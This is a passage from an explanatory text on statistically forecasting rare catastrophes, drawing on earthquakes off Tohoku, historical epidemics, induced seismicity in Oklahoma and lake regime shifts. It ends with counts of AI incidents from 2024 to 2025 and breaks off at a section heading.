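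Seth Stein and Emile Okal, in Eos (2011), explain why it had seemed reasonable to expect earthquakes of about magnitude 8 off Tohoku. The available history contained nothing larger, and a theory explained why. In 1980 two seismologists had compared the largest known earthquakes at different subduction zones, where one plate slides beneath another. Magnitude 9 earthquakes had occurred only where the sinking plate was younger than 80 million years and moved faster than 50 millimetres a year. This made physical sense because a young plate is buoyant and a fast one should increase friction, both of which would press the two plates together more firmly. The plate off Tohoku is old, and the theory gave a maximum magnitude of 8.2 to 8.35 there.

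The theory also allowed at most magnitude 8 off Sumatra, where a magnitude 9.3 earthquake struck in December 2004. Stein and Okal then rechecked the correlation with better plate speeds and new evidence of old earthquakes, including the one at Cascadia in 1700, and found that it disappeared. It had appeared because magnitude 9 earthquakes happen less than once a decade worldwide and seismometers date only from the 1880s, so instruments had not yet recorded one in most of the zones capable of it.

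Planners had also divided faults into segments and assumed that each would break separately, but several broke together at both Sumatra and Tohoku. Stein and Okal say that the revised ideas were still too new in 2011 to have changed Japan's defences.

### Why the largest event on record is usually too small

The largest earthquake in a short catalogue is usually smaller than the largest possible one. Kagan and Jackson estimate that magnitude 9 earthquakes occur off Tohoku about every 350 years. At that rate, the chance that 110 years of instrumental records would contain one is 1 − e^(−110/350), or 27%. Even if nothing about the fault changes, the largest earthquake across the last 110 years and the next 110 is equally likely to fall in either period, so a planner who builds for the largest recorded earthquake has a 50% chance of seeing a larger one in the next 110 years.

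Pooling data from several places can lengthen a record. Kagan and Jackson studied 18 subduction zones, of which only five had an earthquake of magnitude 9 or more in about 110 years. Someone who judged each zone by its own history would have called the other 13 safe from one. The corner magnitudes they calculated for the zones did not differ by more than chance could explain, so Kagan and Jackson treat every zone as capable of magnitude 9. The estimates are noisy enough to hide some real differences, but for a planner, wrongly assuming that a zone is dangerous does much less harm than wrongly assuming that it is safe.

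Pooling also allows a test of the extrapolation. Before the Sumatra earthquake, Bird and Kagan estimated that all subduction zones together produce about 77 earthquakes per year above magnitude 5.7, with b = 0.96. Extended to magnitude 9, this gives 5.2 earthquakes per century, and five occurred in the past hundred years. Kagan and Jackson call the near-perfect match a coincidence, since chance alone would often produce three or seven. The match is still good evidence that the size-frequency relation continues to magnitude 9 worldwide.

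For a single zone, small earthquakes are much less useful for estimating the corner magnitude, where the line bends. Records for the Japan-Kuril-Kamchatka zone up to the end of 2010 gave a best estimate of 8.7 and a lower limit of about 8.2, but no upper limit. Even the lower limit was higher than the official figure for Tohoku, so the data available before the earthquake could show that the map was wrong, but not by how much.

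### The conservation of seismic moment

To find an upper limit, Kagan and Jackson used the movement of the plates. If two plates converge at a steady speed and the fault between them is locked, the missing slip has to catch up sooner or later. Over a long enough time, the moment that earthquakes release must therefore equal the moment that the plates build up. This yearly supply is

coupling × stiffness × width × length × plate speed

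where width and length are those of the fault, and coupling is the share of the plate motion that is released in earthquakes. The rest is slow sliding that nobody feels.

Kagan and Jackson cite an estimate that plate motion off Tohoku builds up 1.63 × 10²⁰ newton-metres of seismic moment a year. A magnitude 7.7 earthquake releases about 3.5 × 10²⁰, so if earthquakes never got any larger, there would have to be one about every two years. At the average rate for the surrounding zone, a stretch of fault as long as Tohoku's has one only about every 20 years. Unless most of the plate motion was happening without earthquakes, larger earthquakes had to make up the difference. A magnitude 9 earthquake releases as much moment as the plates build up in about 190 years. Smaller earthquakes release some of that moment, so the real interval between magnitude 9 earthquakes is longer.

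The full calculation finds the corner moment C at which the whole range of earthquakes, from moderate to giant, adds up to the supply. When b is 1, C is proportional to

(moment supplied per year / number of moderate earthquakes per year)³

For subduction zones, the estimated corner magnitude was 9.0 to 9.7. But C is proportional to the cube of the supply, so doubling the supply multiplies C by eight and adds 0.6 to the corner magnitude. Estimates of the width of the fault that produces earthquakes range from 30 to 104 kilometres, which is enough by itself to change the corner magnitude by a full unit.

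This weakens the claim that the method would have given a warning. Kagan had used it in 1997 with a width of 30 kilometres and got a maximum magnitude of 8.5 to 8.7. In 2004, different assumptions about the plates gave 9.6. A reader of this work before 2011 would have learned that the official maximum was much too low, but would have found estimates ranging from 8.5 to 9.6.

The estimated interval of 300 to 400 years is also harder to reconcile with history than Kagan and Jackson suggest. The last comparable earthquake before 2011 may have been in 869, 1,142 years earlier. By the rule of three, a gap that long has less than a 5% chance if the average interval is shorter than about 380 years, which covers most of their range. They reply that an earthquake in 1611 may have been as large, and that a giant earthquake can leave a modest tsunami deposit. Other researchers propose intervals of 260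 to 880 years or 500 to 1,000 years.

### How firmly the plates were locked

Coupling was the hardest part of the supply to measure. On the Kuril trench, just north of Tohoku, recorded earthquakes accounted for only about a third of the plate motion, and seismologists had assumed that most of the rest occurred without earthquakes. Old tsunami deposits later showed that much larger earthquakes had accounted for a good part of the rest.

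Satellite positioning revealed only part of the danger before the 2011 Tohoku earthquake. *Insights from the great 2011 Japan earthquake* (Lay and Kanamori, 2011) explains that stations across Japan had shown for 15 years that the deeper part of the fault was locked. But the stations were on land, far from the shallow part near the ocean trench, and in most studies, researchers assumed that this part was accumulating no strain. It slipped 60 to 80 metres in 2011, the largest displacement ever measured in an earthquake. Instruments on the sea floor had just begun to show that it was locked, and Lay and Kanamori think a few more years of such measurements would probably have made the danger clearer.

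Researchers who agree on the coupling still have to choose how the distribution ends. Hirose, Maeda and Yoshida (2016), in *Maximum Magnitude of Subduction-Zone Earthquake around Eastern Japan*, assumed 60% coupling and applied two curves to the same earthquakes. A Gutenberg-Richter line with a sharp cut-off gave a maximum magnitude of 9.26 off Tohoku. A curve that bends down gradually towards its limit gave 10.03, which corresponds to about 14 times the seismic moment of a 9.26 earthquake.

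Magnitude 10 earthquakes show how little the data constrain the far tail. The USGS rules them out because no known fault is long enough. Kagan and Jackson extrapolate from the lengths of smaller ruptures and estimate that a magnitude 10 rupture would be about 2,100 kilometres long, which would fit on the 3,000-kilometre trench from Japan to Kamchatka. Their tapered formula gives very different rates for corner magnitudes that a century of records is too short to distinguish. A corner magnitude of 10.0, near the top of the plausible range, gives one magnitude 10 earthquake worldwide about every 475 years, while the best estimate they cite, 9.58, gives one about every 12,600 years.

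### Epidemics since 1600

Epidemics have no equivalent of plate motion to limit their size, so researchers must rely on the sizes of past ones. In *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021) compiled 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945. They stopped at 1945 because later vaccines and treatments changed how epidemics end. The duration and number of deaths are known for 182 of the epidemics. Another 108 are known to have killed fewer than 10,000 people, and only the dates are known for the remaining 105.

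Marani and colleagues measure an epidemic's intensity as deaths per year per 1,000 people in the world. The 1918 influenza, with about 32 million deaths, reached 5.7. COVID-19 was at 0.33 by mid-2021. A generalized Pareto distribution with ξ = 1.40 fits the intensities well over almost four orders of magnitude, so making an epidemic ten times as intense makes it only about five times as rare. Of all epidemics, 38% exceed the threshold of 0.001, and σ is 0.0113. The chance that any one epidemic is at least as intense as the 1918 influenza is then

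0.38 × (1 + 1.40 × 5.699/0.0113)^(−1/1.40) = 0.0035

or about 1 in 285.

The yearly chance also depends on the number of epidemics, which varied ninefold over the period. If P is the chance that one epidemic stays below a given intensity, the chance that all n epidemics in a year do so is Pⁿ. Marani and colleagues average Pⁿ over the years in each 20-year window and subtract the result from 1 to get the yearly chance that at least one epidemic reaches that intensity. In the original paper, the yearly chance of an epidemic like that of 1918 ranged from 0.27% to 1.9%. One would occur every 400 years on average at the rate of new epidemics in 2000 to 2019.

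### A wrong number and a misread one

Those figures are out of date. The journal published *Correction for Marani et al., Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (2023), and the page for the data, *A Global Epidemics Dataset (1500-2020)* (2021), now includes corrected code. The corrected range is 0.11% to 0.89% a year, and the average interval is 879 years.

The publicity for the original paper made a separate mistake by combining numbers for two different events. Duke-NUS's *Large pandemics are statistically more likely than we thought* reported a 2% yearly chance of a pandemic with an impact like that of COVID-19, "meaning that" someone born in 2000 had about a 38% chance of having experienced one by 2021. The 2% is rounded from 1 in 59, the original estimate for COVID-19's observed intensity. The 38% is the chance over a 100-year lifetime of a pandemic eight times as intense,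 which is how bad Marani and colleagues thought COVID-19 might have been without lockdowns and other restrictions. It comes from an interval of 209 years: 1 − (1 − 1/209)¹⁰⁰ = 0.38. The mistake is easy to miss because a 2% yearly chance happens to give a similar figure, 35%, over 21 years.

| Epidemic at least as intense as | Average interval, original | Average interval, corrected | Chance in 100 years, original | Chance in 100 years, corrected |
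|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 as observed | 59 years | 129 years | 82% | 54% |
| COVID-19 multiplied by eight | 209 years | 523 years | 38% | 17% |
| The 1918 influenza | 400 years | 879 years | 22% | 11% |

The summary box of the corrected paper still has the 38%.

The corrected estimate is far outside the original 95% interval for the return time of an event like that of 1918, which was 332 to 489 years. Marani and colleagues calculated that interval by randomly changing each recorded intensity by up to 50% and refitting the curve. This method accounts for errors in old death counts, but not for errors in the code or the possibility that the tail has a different shape.

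The most ambitious use of the curve was to estimate the risk of human extinction. In a conference abstract, Marani and colleagues calculated that a pandemic killing most of the world's population would occur on average within 12,000 years. Duke-NUS changed this to a pandemic that eliminates all human life. A pandemic that killed half of humanity in a year would be almost 90 times as intense as the 1918 influenza, the most extreme event in the data. The Duke-NUS version also implies a yearly risk above the ceiling of 1 in 14,000 that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues derived from how long humans have survived. Modern travel may have raised the risk, but it is at least as likely that the power law stops holding at scales far smaller than extinction.

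### Seventy-two epidemics and three curves

Cirillo and Taleb studied total deaths instead of intensity. They listed 72 epidemics that each killed at least 1,000 people, from the plague of Athens in 429 BC to COVID-19. The median death toll was 76,000, but the average was 4.9 million. The Black Death alone accounts for almost 40% of the deaths.

Cirillo and Taleb fitted a generalized Pareto distribution to the 25 epidemics with more than about 200,000 deaths and estimated its shape parameter, ξ, at 1.62, with a standard error of 0.52. When ξ is 1 or more, the distribution has an infinite average, and the average of the data never settles because sooner or later a new event is large enough to change it. The real average has to be finite, since no epidemic can kill more people than are alive. To account for this limit, they stretched the scale so that the world's population, 7.7 billion, corresponded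 to infinity, fitted the curve on that scale, and converted the result back. This gave an average of 20.1 million deaths for epidemics above the threshold, compared with 13.9 million in the data. The difference represents epidemics larger than any so far, which the sample average leaves out.

Corral (2020), in *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics*, accepts that a power law may fit these data but shows that the data don't require one. A log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the death toll follows a bell curve, fits all 72 epidemics well. Its tail is thinner than a power law's, and its average is finite. Corral drew random samples from this distribution and ran the tests that Cirillo and Taleb had used to show a power law. The results looked just like those for the real epidemics.

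The published parameters are enough to calculate what each curve implies for an epidemic as deadly as the Black Death and for one that kills a billion people:

| Curve fitted to the 72 epidemics | Share with at least 140 million deaths | Share with at least 1 billion deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Corral's power law, above 33,000 deaths | 1 in 30 | 1 in 58 |
| Cirillo and Taleb's generalized Pareto | 1 in 75 | 1 in 260 |
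| Corral's log-normal | 1 in 81 | 1 in 390 |

For a billion deaths, Cirillo and Taleb's curve is closer to the log-normal than to Corral's own power law, so whether the tail is a true power law matters less here than the choice of threshold. The curves would separate further for larger epidemics, but at those sizes the limit set by the world's population also starts to matter.

Statistical error matters just as much. An epidemic 100 times as large is about 66 times as rare if ξ is one standard error below Cirillo and Taleb's estimate, but only about 9 times as rare if ξ is one standard error above it. Marani and colleagues' 1.40 is well within one standard error of that estimate, but the two studies use different measures of size and draw on many of the same epidemics, so their agreement is only modest support.

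### When the extrapolation is justified

To get from small events to large ones, a forecaster needs a measure of size that means the same thing throughout the range. Seismic moment and deaths both qualify, whereas the severity scores that people assign to AI incidents may not. The extrapolation then depends on four premises, which held to different degrees in the three cases:

| Premise | Earthquakes off Tohoku | Marani and colleagues | Cirillo and Taleb |
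|---|---|---|---|
| One mechanism produces small and large events | Mostly held | Plausible but unexplained | Plausible but unexplained |
| The record is complete above some size | Held for moderate earthquakes | Doubtful, especially early on | Failed |
| There is a justified upper limit | Held in principle, but imprecise | No limit set | True limit, but far beyond the data |
| The process is stationary | Held for plate motion, less so for earthquake counts | Assumed for sizes, not for numbers | Assumed |

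Kagan and Jackson found that rupture length grows with moment in the same way from moderate earthquakes up to the largest, which supports a single mechanism. But that explanation is incomplete, because the 2011 rupture joined a shallow part of the fault that moved slowly with a deeper part that moved fast. Lay and Kanamori say that no hazard model for the region had anticipated such a combination. For epidemics, the best evidence for a single mechanism is that diseases as different as plague and influenza seem to follow one curve, though Marani and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet derived that curve from how infections spread.

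The main weakness of Cirillo and Taleb's data is incompleteness. Their list contains only one epidemic between 735 and 1485, the Black Death, but about one every two years after 2000. Of the 17 epidemics with fewer than 10,000 deaths, only two are from before 1813. Leaving out small epidemics makes large ones look like a bigger share of the total. Cirillo and Taleb tested their result by altering and omitting some of the data, but, as Corral objects, resampling a biased list cannot restore the missing epidemics. Corral did find a similar power law in the 50 epidemics from 1485 to 2000, a period that the list covers more evenly and that excludes the Black Death, so the slope may be less biased than the gaps in the list suggest.

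The moment calculation needed only a good count of moderate earthquakes, which seismologists have had since 1977. Even that count can distort the estimate if it covers an unusual period. The 2004 Sumatra earthquake, one of the largest ever recorded, set off so many aftershocks that the yearly number of earthquakes in its zone more than tripled. Because the formula divides a fixed total moment among more earthquakes, the zone's estimated corner magnitude then fell by about 0.9.

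For epidemics, the rate of new outbreaks is the part of the estimate most likely to change. Marani and colleagues estimate that the average interval between epidemics like the 1918 influenza was 181 years around 1918 and is 879 years today, entirely because fewer epidemics started each year from 2000 to 2019. They also expect environmental change to triple the rate of new diseases in the coming decades, which would shorten the interval to 292 years.

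## When the background rate itself changes

If a region has ten times its usual number of earthquakes in a year, the increase may be temporary, or earthquakes there may have become more common. The count alone isn't enough to tell which, and the two explanations give forecasts for the next year that differ by a factor of ten.

The rate of a process can change in three main ways. In a cluster, one event sets off others, and the rate then returns to its old level. In a lasting shift, an outside cause holds the rate at a new level for as long as the cause continues. A system approaching a threshold may show no change in its rate until a small further push tips it into a different state.

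### Clusters and the ETAS model

Seismologists usually describe clusters with the epidemic-type aftershock sequence model, or ETAS. It treats earthquakes rather like infections, in that any earthquake can trigger others, which can trigger more. Zhuang and Sornette (2026), in *How to quantify earthquake predictability?*, give the expected rate at time t as

λ(t) = μ + Σ κ(mᵢ) × g(t − tᵢ)

where the sum covers every earlier earthquake i, with magnitude mᵢ and time tᵢ. The terms are as follows:

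- μ is the steady background, the rate of earthquakes that no earlier earthquake triggered. The slow loading of faults by moving plates produces them.
- κ(m) = A × e^(α(m − m₀)) is the number of earthquakes that one of magnitude m triggers directly. A and α are constants, and m₀ is the smallest magnitude in the count.
- g(t) = ((p − 1)/c) × (1 + t/c)^(−p) spreads those triggered earthquakes over time. Most come soon, and the rest arrive more and more slowly. The constants c and p set the pace.

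The model draws the magnitude of each new earthquake from the Gutenberg-Richter relation, regardless of the size of the earthquake that triggered it. A triggered earthquake is therefore occasionally larger than its trigger, and seismologists then reclassify the earlier one as a foreshock.

Suppose a region's steady background rate is one earthquake of magnitude 3 or more every 100 days. Let A be 0.12, c be 0.01 days and p be 1.2, and let each extra unit of magnitude multiply the number of triggered earthquakes by 6.3. A magnitude 5 earthquake then directly triggers 0.12 × 6.3², or 4.8, earthquakes on average. About 60% of them come within a day, 73% within a week and 80% within a month. The expected number of earthquakes in the first week rises from 0.07 to about 3.6, a 50-fold increase.

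If the Gutenberg-Richter b-value is 1, one in 10,000 of these earthquakes reaches magnitude 7. The chance of a magnitude 7 earthquake in that week also rises about 50-fold, but only from 1 in 143,000 to 1 in 2,800. Aftershocks of aftershocks would raise it a little further.

In this example, each earthquake directly triggers an average of 0.6 others. Each background earthquake therefore leads to an average of 1 + 0.6 + 0.36 + … = 2.5 earthquakes, including itself. If each earthquake directly triggered an average of 0.9 others, the total would be 10, and at 0.99 it would be 100. At 1 or more, the model has no stable long-run rate.

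### Large increases in small probabilities

On March 24, 2009, a magnitude 4.8 earthquake struck near Bombay Beach, California, close to the southern end of the San Andreas fault. The nearest segment of the fault had about a 24% chance of a magnitude 7 earthquake in 30 years, or 1 in 10,000 over four days. According to *Operational Earthquake Forecasting* (Jordan and Jones, 2010), the state's advisory council put the chance of one over the next several days at 1 to 5%, which was 100 to 500 times the usual figure. No such earthquake followed. In the alert system's nearly 20 years of use, the estimate for the southern San Andreas passed 5% only twice and never reached 25%.

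Japan issues similar advisories. After a magnitude 7.7 earthquake off its north-eastern coast on April 20, 2026, officials put the chance of a "megaquake" (magnitude 8 or more) in the following week at 1%, compared with 0.1% normally, as Yamaguchi (2026) reports in *Japan warns of slightly increased risk of mega-quake*. They told residents of 182 cities, towns and villages to be ready to evacuate, and lifted the advisory a week later, according to Jiji Press' *Quake Advisory Lifted 1 Week after Major Temblor off Northeastern Japan* (2026). An advisory the previous December had also passed without a major earthquake, CFJC Today reported.

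Two quiet weeks are no evidence against the 1% figure, which implies that about 99 of every 100 advisories will pass without a megaquake. By the rule of three, rejecting that figure would take about 300 advisories in a row without one. A leaflet from Japan's Cabinet Office gives two precedents as reasons to take the advisories seriously. In 1963 a magnitude 7.0 earthquake came 18 hours before one of magnitude 8.5, and in 2011 a magnitude 7.3 earthquake came two days before the Tohoku earthquake.

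Officials can also err by playing down a small probability. Small earthquakes became more frequent around the Italian city of L'Aquila in January 2009. On March 31 a government commission concluded there was no reason to consider them precursors of a strong earthquake, and on April 6 one of magnitude 6.3 killed about 300 people. Jordan and Jones note that most swarms of small earthquakes in Italy are not followed by a strong one, but that most seismologists would still have judged the risk higher than in a normal week. An accurate forecast would have given a probability well above normal but still low.

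Worldwide, fewer than 10% of earthquakes are followed by a larger one within three days and 10 kilometres, and fewer than half of large earthquakes have a foreshock by that definition. An official who ordered an evacuation after every possible foreshock would be wrong more than nine times out of ten and still miss most large earthquakes. An international commission set up after the L'Aquila earthquake (Jordan, Chen and colleagues, 2011, *Operational Earthquake Forecasting*) reviewed proposed precursors, including radon, electrical signals and animal behaviour, and found that none had yet produced a successful method of short-term prediction.

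### A traffic light for foreshocks

Officials could do much better if they could tell foreshocks from ordinary aftershocks during a sequence. Gulia and Wiemer (2019), in *Real-time discrimination of earthquake foreshocks and aftershocks*, propose using b, which is lower when large earthquakes are more common relative to small ones. Laboratory and field studies link a low b to high stress in the rock. After most large earthquakes, b near the fault rises by about 20%. Gulia and Wiemer suggest that if b falls instead, stress on nearby faults has probably increased and a larger earthquake may follow.

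The idea came from two earthquake sequences in 2016. In Italy, a magnitude 6.2 earthquake at Amatrice was followed two months later by a magnitude 6.6 earthquake near Norcia. In Japan, a magnitude 6.5 earthquake at Kumamoto was followed 28 hours later by a magnitude 7.3 earthquake. Between the two large earthquakes in each place, b was below its earlier level, and it rose after the second. Gulia and Wiemer turned this pattern into a traffic-light system, in which a rise in b of 10% or more is green, a fall of 10% or more is red, and anything between is yellow.

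They then went back over 58 past sequences, but had good enough data for only 29 readings. Eighteen were green, eight yellow and three red. Two of the red readings, at Amatrice and Kumamoto, preceded larger earthquakes, and the third was a false alarm. No larger earthquake followed a green reading. Of the 21 green and red readings, 20 were right, an accuracy of 95%.

Always predicting that no larger earthquake would follow would have been right in 19 of the same 21 cases, or 90%. Both successes also came from the sequences that had suggested the idea. Even if they had been independent tests, a method that recognised only 22% of foreshock sequences would have had a 5% chance of recognising both. Gulia and Wiemer acknowledge that they need more successful warnings and tests on future earthquakes, which will take many years.

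The first new test was at Ridgecrest in California, where a magnitude 6.4 earthquake on July 4, 2019 was followed by a magnitude 7.1 earthquake the next day. Gulia, Wiemer and Vannucci (2020), in *Pseudoprospective Evaluation of the Foreshock Traffic-Light System in Ridgecrest*, reported that the system succeeded. In a conference abstract, Gulia and Wiemer (2020) reported that b fell by 23% after the first earthquake, which produced a red signal, and was 26% above the background after the second, which produced a green one.

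Dascher-Cousineau, Lay and Brodsky (2020), in *Two Foreshock Sequences Post Gulia and Wiemer (2019)*, got a red light and then a yellow one from the same earthquake sequence. Users must decide when the background record starts, which fault plane broke, and how many hours of incomplete data to discard after a large earthquake. The paper varied these and similar choices within reasonable limits 1,000 times. Only 7.4% of the runs identified both the foreshocks and the aftershocks correctly, while 76.7% were neutral. In Puerto Rico, the light was still red in February 2020, five weeks after a magnitude 6.4 earthquake, and no larger earthquake had followed.

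Gulia and Wiemer replied that this test was unfair because it departed from their method in at least six ways and used only 1% of the available Ridgecrest data. Dascher-Cousineau, Lay and Brodsky (2021), in *Reply to "Comment on 'Two Foreshock Sequences Post Gulia and Wiemer (2019)'"*, answered that four of the six supposed departures followed the published instructions. Two expert groups had applied the method to the same earthquakes and got different colours, so an official could not have relied on it, whichever group is right.

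Gulia, Wiemer and colleagues (2024), in *Improving the Foreshock Traffic Light Systems for Real-Time Discrimination*, have since automated these choices. The new version can give a reading one hour after an earthquake of magnitude 6 or more, and its readings matched what happened in six further sequences. This answers the most serious practical objection, but those sequences had also already happened. Zhuang and Sornette consider the value of changes in b still unproven. They add that foreshocks mostly behave as ETAS predicts, with no special process to set them apart.

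### Three alarm rules in Italy

Biondini, D'Orazio and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-prospective earthquake forecasting experiment in Italy*, compared simple alarm rules on a larger sample. They tuned each rule on Italian earthquakes from 1990 to 2004 and then applied it to 2005–2022, when there were 34 earthquakes of magnitude 5 or more to predict. They covered the map with overlapping squares about 42 kilometres across, and each alarm applied to one square. The percentages in brackets are the share of the total area and time under alarm.

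| Rule for raising an alarm | Number of alarms | Earthquakes caught by one-day alarms | Earthquakes caught by one-year alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| b falls below 0.9 | 1,796 | 50% (0.05%) | 68% (8.6%) |
| An earthquake of magnitude 4.2 to 4.8 occurs | 782 | 47% (0.01%) | 79% (3.4%) |
| ETAS rate exceeds 1 in 100,000 per day | More than 1.6 million | 97% (20.8%) | 100% (33.4%) |

All three rules did far better than chance. But the foreshock rule issued 782 one-day alarms and caught 16 earthquakes, so the great majority were false. The b rule needed more than twice as many one-day alarms for a similar result. With one-year alarms, it caught fewer earthquakes than the foreshock rule while covering more area and time.

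The ETAS rule missed almost no earthquakes because its threshold was so low. A rate of 1 in 100,000 per day is one earthquake every 274 years, which hardly justifies an alarm. ETAS is more useful as a source of probabilities, which users can weigh against the cost of each precaution.

### Oklahoma's lasting shift

Oil and gas wells in Oklahoma also bring up large amounts of salty water, and companies inject much of it into deep rock. This raises the fluid pressure in old faults and lets them slip more easily. Oklahoma used to have a few earthquakes a year of magnitude 3 or more, but injection raised the number to hundreds.

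The USGS found that the rate of such earthquakes in the United States grew rapidly from 2008 to 2015, whereas an aftershock sequence would have faded. In the ETAS model, a temporary cluster leaves the background rate μ unchanged, but injection in Oklahoma was continually starting new sequences, raising μ.

USGS hazard maps normally cover the next 50 years, and the 2014 edition left out induced earthquakes, those caused by human activity. The agency supplemented it with its first one-year forecast, *2016 One-year seismic hazard forecast for the Central and Eastern United States* (Petersen, Mueller and colleagues, 2016). The forecast chance of damaging shaking that year was 5 to 12% in north-central Oklahoma and southern Kansas, similar to parts of California. Near some active injection areas, the hazard was more than three times that on the 2014 map. Where induced earthquakes had stopped,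 Petersen and colleagues went back to the 2014 figure.

Extending those rates over 50 years would have given a 92% to 99.8% chance of damaging shaking. That would be correct only if companies kept injecting at the same pace for that long, which depends on oil prices and regulators. A one-year forecast also assumes a constant rate, but over a period short enough for the assumption to be tolerable.

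Forecasters also have to decide how much of the past to use. Suppose a region has 2 earthquakes a year for nine years and 200 in the tenth. The ten-year average, about 22, would be nine times too low if the new rate continued. A forecast of 200 would be right in that case, but 100 times too high if injection stopped and the old rate returned. USGS combined rates from several periods, according to its summary of the 2016 forecast.

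The next year's forecast was lower. Petersen, Mueller and colleagues (2017), in *2017 One-Year Seismic Hazard Forecast for the Central and Eastern United States*, link the decline to reduced injection, but still put the hazard at hundreds of times its level before about 2008. According to a USGS news release, about 3.5 million people lived with a significant potential for damaging induced shaking, half the 2016 figure. By 2018 earthquake rates had been falling for three years. A method that carries recent rates forward tends to forecast too few earthquakes while the rate is rising and too many while it is falling. Forecasters could reduce this lag by using planned injection as the measure of exposure, if they know how many earthquakes each unit of injected water causes.

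### The largest induced earthquakes

Researchers disagreed about whether injection also limits the size of the earthquakes it causes. Maurer and Segall (2018) describe the two views. An induced earthquake might stay within the rock the injected water has reached, so the volume of water sets a maximum size. Or it might, once started, grow like any natural earthquake.

Van der Elst, Page and colleagues (2016), in *Induced earthquake magnitudes are as large as (statistically) expected*, tested this by comparing the largest earthquakes with the number of small ones. If N earthquakes exceed magnitude m₀, the Gutenberg-Richter relation gives N × 10^(−b(m − m₀)) above any larger magnitude m. The largest should be roughly where that number falls to one, at

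m = m₀ + log₁₀(N)/b

If b is 1, a thousand earthquakes of magnitude 3 or more should include one of about magnitude 6, and ten thousand should include one of about magnitude 7. The largest induced earthquakes were about as large as this kind of calculation predicts. Van der Elst and colleagues conclude that the volume of water controls how many earthquakes start, while the natural stresses and faults control how large they grow. They recommend using the same maximum magnitude for induced earthquakes as for natural ones.

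For injection sites, this supports the assumption that ten times as many small earthquakes means ten times as many large ones. It is weaker evidence about earthquakes larger than any recorded. A thousand earthquakes of magnitude 3 or more would include one of magnitude 7 only about 10% of the time, so the data would usually look the same with or without a limit just below magnitude 7. Van der Elst and colleagues caution against treating the largest earthquakes so far as the largest possible.

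### Approaching a threshold

A shallow lake can take in fertiliser from nearby farms for years with little visible change, then turn green with algae within a few seasons. Water plants help keep the lake clear, partly by holding the mud in place. Algae shade the plants, and once too many plants have died, the lake can stay murky even if farmers cut fertiliser back to its earlier level. If the lake has never shifted like this before, its record contains no earlier case from which to calculate a rate.

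In *Early-warning signals for critical transitions*, Marten Scheffer and colleagues (2009) suggest watching how a system recovers from small disturbances. Near many thresholds, the forces that restore the old state weaken, so recovery takes longer, a pattern called critical slowing down. A disturbance of size x₀ shrinks to x₀ × e^(−kt) after time t, where k is the recovery rate, and k approaches zero as the system nears the threshold.

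Weather disturbs a lake all the time, so ecologists seldom see a clean recovery. But slower recovery also leaves statistical traces. If they measure the lake at regular intervals, each deviation from its normal state is a fraction φ (phi) of the last one plus a new random shock:

xₙ₊₁ = φxₙ + shock

Here φ is e^(−k), with k measured per interval. It is also the autocorrelation, meaning the correlation between one measurement and the next. The variance of the deviations is the variance of the shocks divided by 1 − φ². As recovery slows, φ rises towards 1 and the variance grows, even if the weather is no rougher than before:

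| Autocorrelation (φ) | Intervals until 90% of a disturbance has gone | Variance, as a multiple of the shocks' variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 1.3 |
| 0.9 | 22 | 5.3 |
| 0.99 | 229 | 50 |

Scheffer and colleagues warn of both false alarms and misses. Stormier weather raises the variance even when no threshold is near, and a slow trend in the data can raise the autocorrelation, so either can cause a false alarm. A miss can occur when a sudden large disturbance pushes a lake across a threshold from far away, because there is no gradual approach to detect.

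Short records also make a change in φ hard to detect. With 50 measurements and a true φ of 0.5, the standard error of the estimate is about 0.12. A rise from 0.5 to 0.7 between two such periods would be only about 1.3 standard errors of the difference, which chance could easily produce. With one measurement a year, the two periods would take a century.

### Tests on lakes

The signals worked in an experiment. Carpenter, Cole and colleagues (2011), in *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts*, gradually added predatory fish to a lake over three years to change its food web, and also monitored an undisturbed neighbouring lake. Warning signals appeared in the altered lake more than a year before the change was complete. But the researchers knew which change to expect, measured the lake intensively and had the second lake for comparison.

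Early-warning indicators gave mixed results when applied to ordinary monitoring records. In *Evaluating early-warning indicators of critical transitions in natural aquatic ecosystems*, Gsell, Scharfenberger and colleagues (2016) tested four indicators on five freshwater systems that had gone through sudden, lasting changes. They found signals in most of the systems, sometimes well before the change, but the four indicators seldom agreed. A manager who didn't know a change was coming would have struggled to decide which indicator to trust.

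O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023) reached a more negative conclusion in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*. In plankton records from lakes around the world, most indicators did no better than chance, and the results depended heavily on how they processed the data. They also found few abrupt changes that fitted the theory of critical transitions. Critical slowing down may therefore occur as a lake slowly approaches a threshold, but be of little use for forecasting abrupt changes that have other causes.

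### False alarms and misses

| Departure from a constant rate | Typical false alarm | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster | More than 90% of earthquakes have no larger one soon afterwards nearby | More than half of large earthquakes have no foreshock |
| Lasting shift | The forecast stays high after injection has fallen | The forecast stays low while injection is raising the rate |
| Approach to a threshold | Rougher weather or a slow trend produces the same signals | A sudden disturbance causes the change without warning |

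Seismologists can measure error rates for clusters because they have many thousands of earthquakes to check. With lasting shifts, forecasters mostly err by recognizing the change late, and they can correct this as new counts arrive. A lake may cross a threshold only once, so its managers have to use error rates from other lakes, where the same signals have worked inconsistently. Forecasters of an unprecedented catastrophe have the same difficulty, and often have no comparable systems to draw on.

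When the kind of change is unclear, a forecaster can give each explanation a probability. Suppose a count reaches ten times its baseline, and a passing cluster and a lasting shift seem equally likely. The expected count for the next year is 5.5 times the baseline, but the actual count will probably be close to either 1 or 10 times, so the forecaster should report both possibilities. If a second high year has a 5% chance under a cluster and a 90% chance under a shift, seeing one raises the probability of a shift from 50% to about 95%. The same comparison applies to an apparent break in the trend of AI capability.

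## Counting AI incidents against the amount of AI use

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm, recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Whether the 2025 count is unusually high depends on the baseline. If the baseline is the 2024 count, 2025 had 129 extra incidents, far more than chance would produce. But Booth (2026) reported in TIME that incidents had already risen by about 50% a year from 2022 to 2024. Extending that trend gives a baseline of about 350, and an excess of about 12 incidents is well within chance.

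Judging whether AI systems are becoming more dangerous to use requires a rate of harm per use, which neither comparison provides. For most kinds of AI incident, nobody knows how much use there was or what share of the harm was recorded in the database.

### What the two main databases collect

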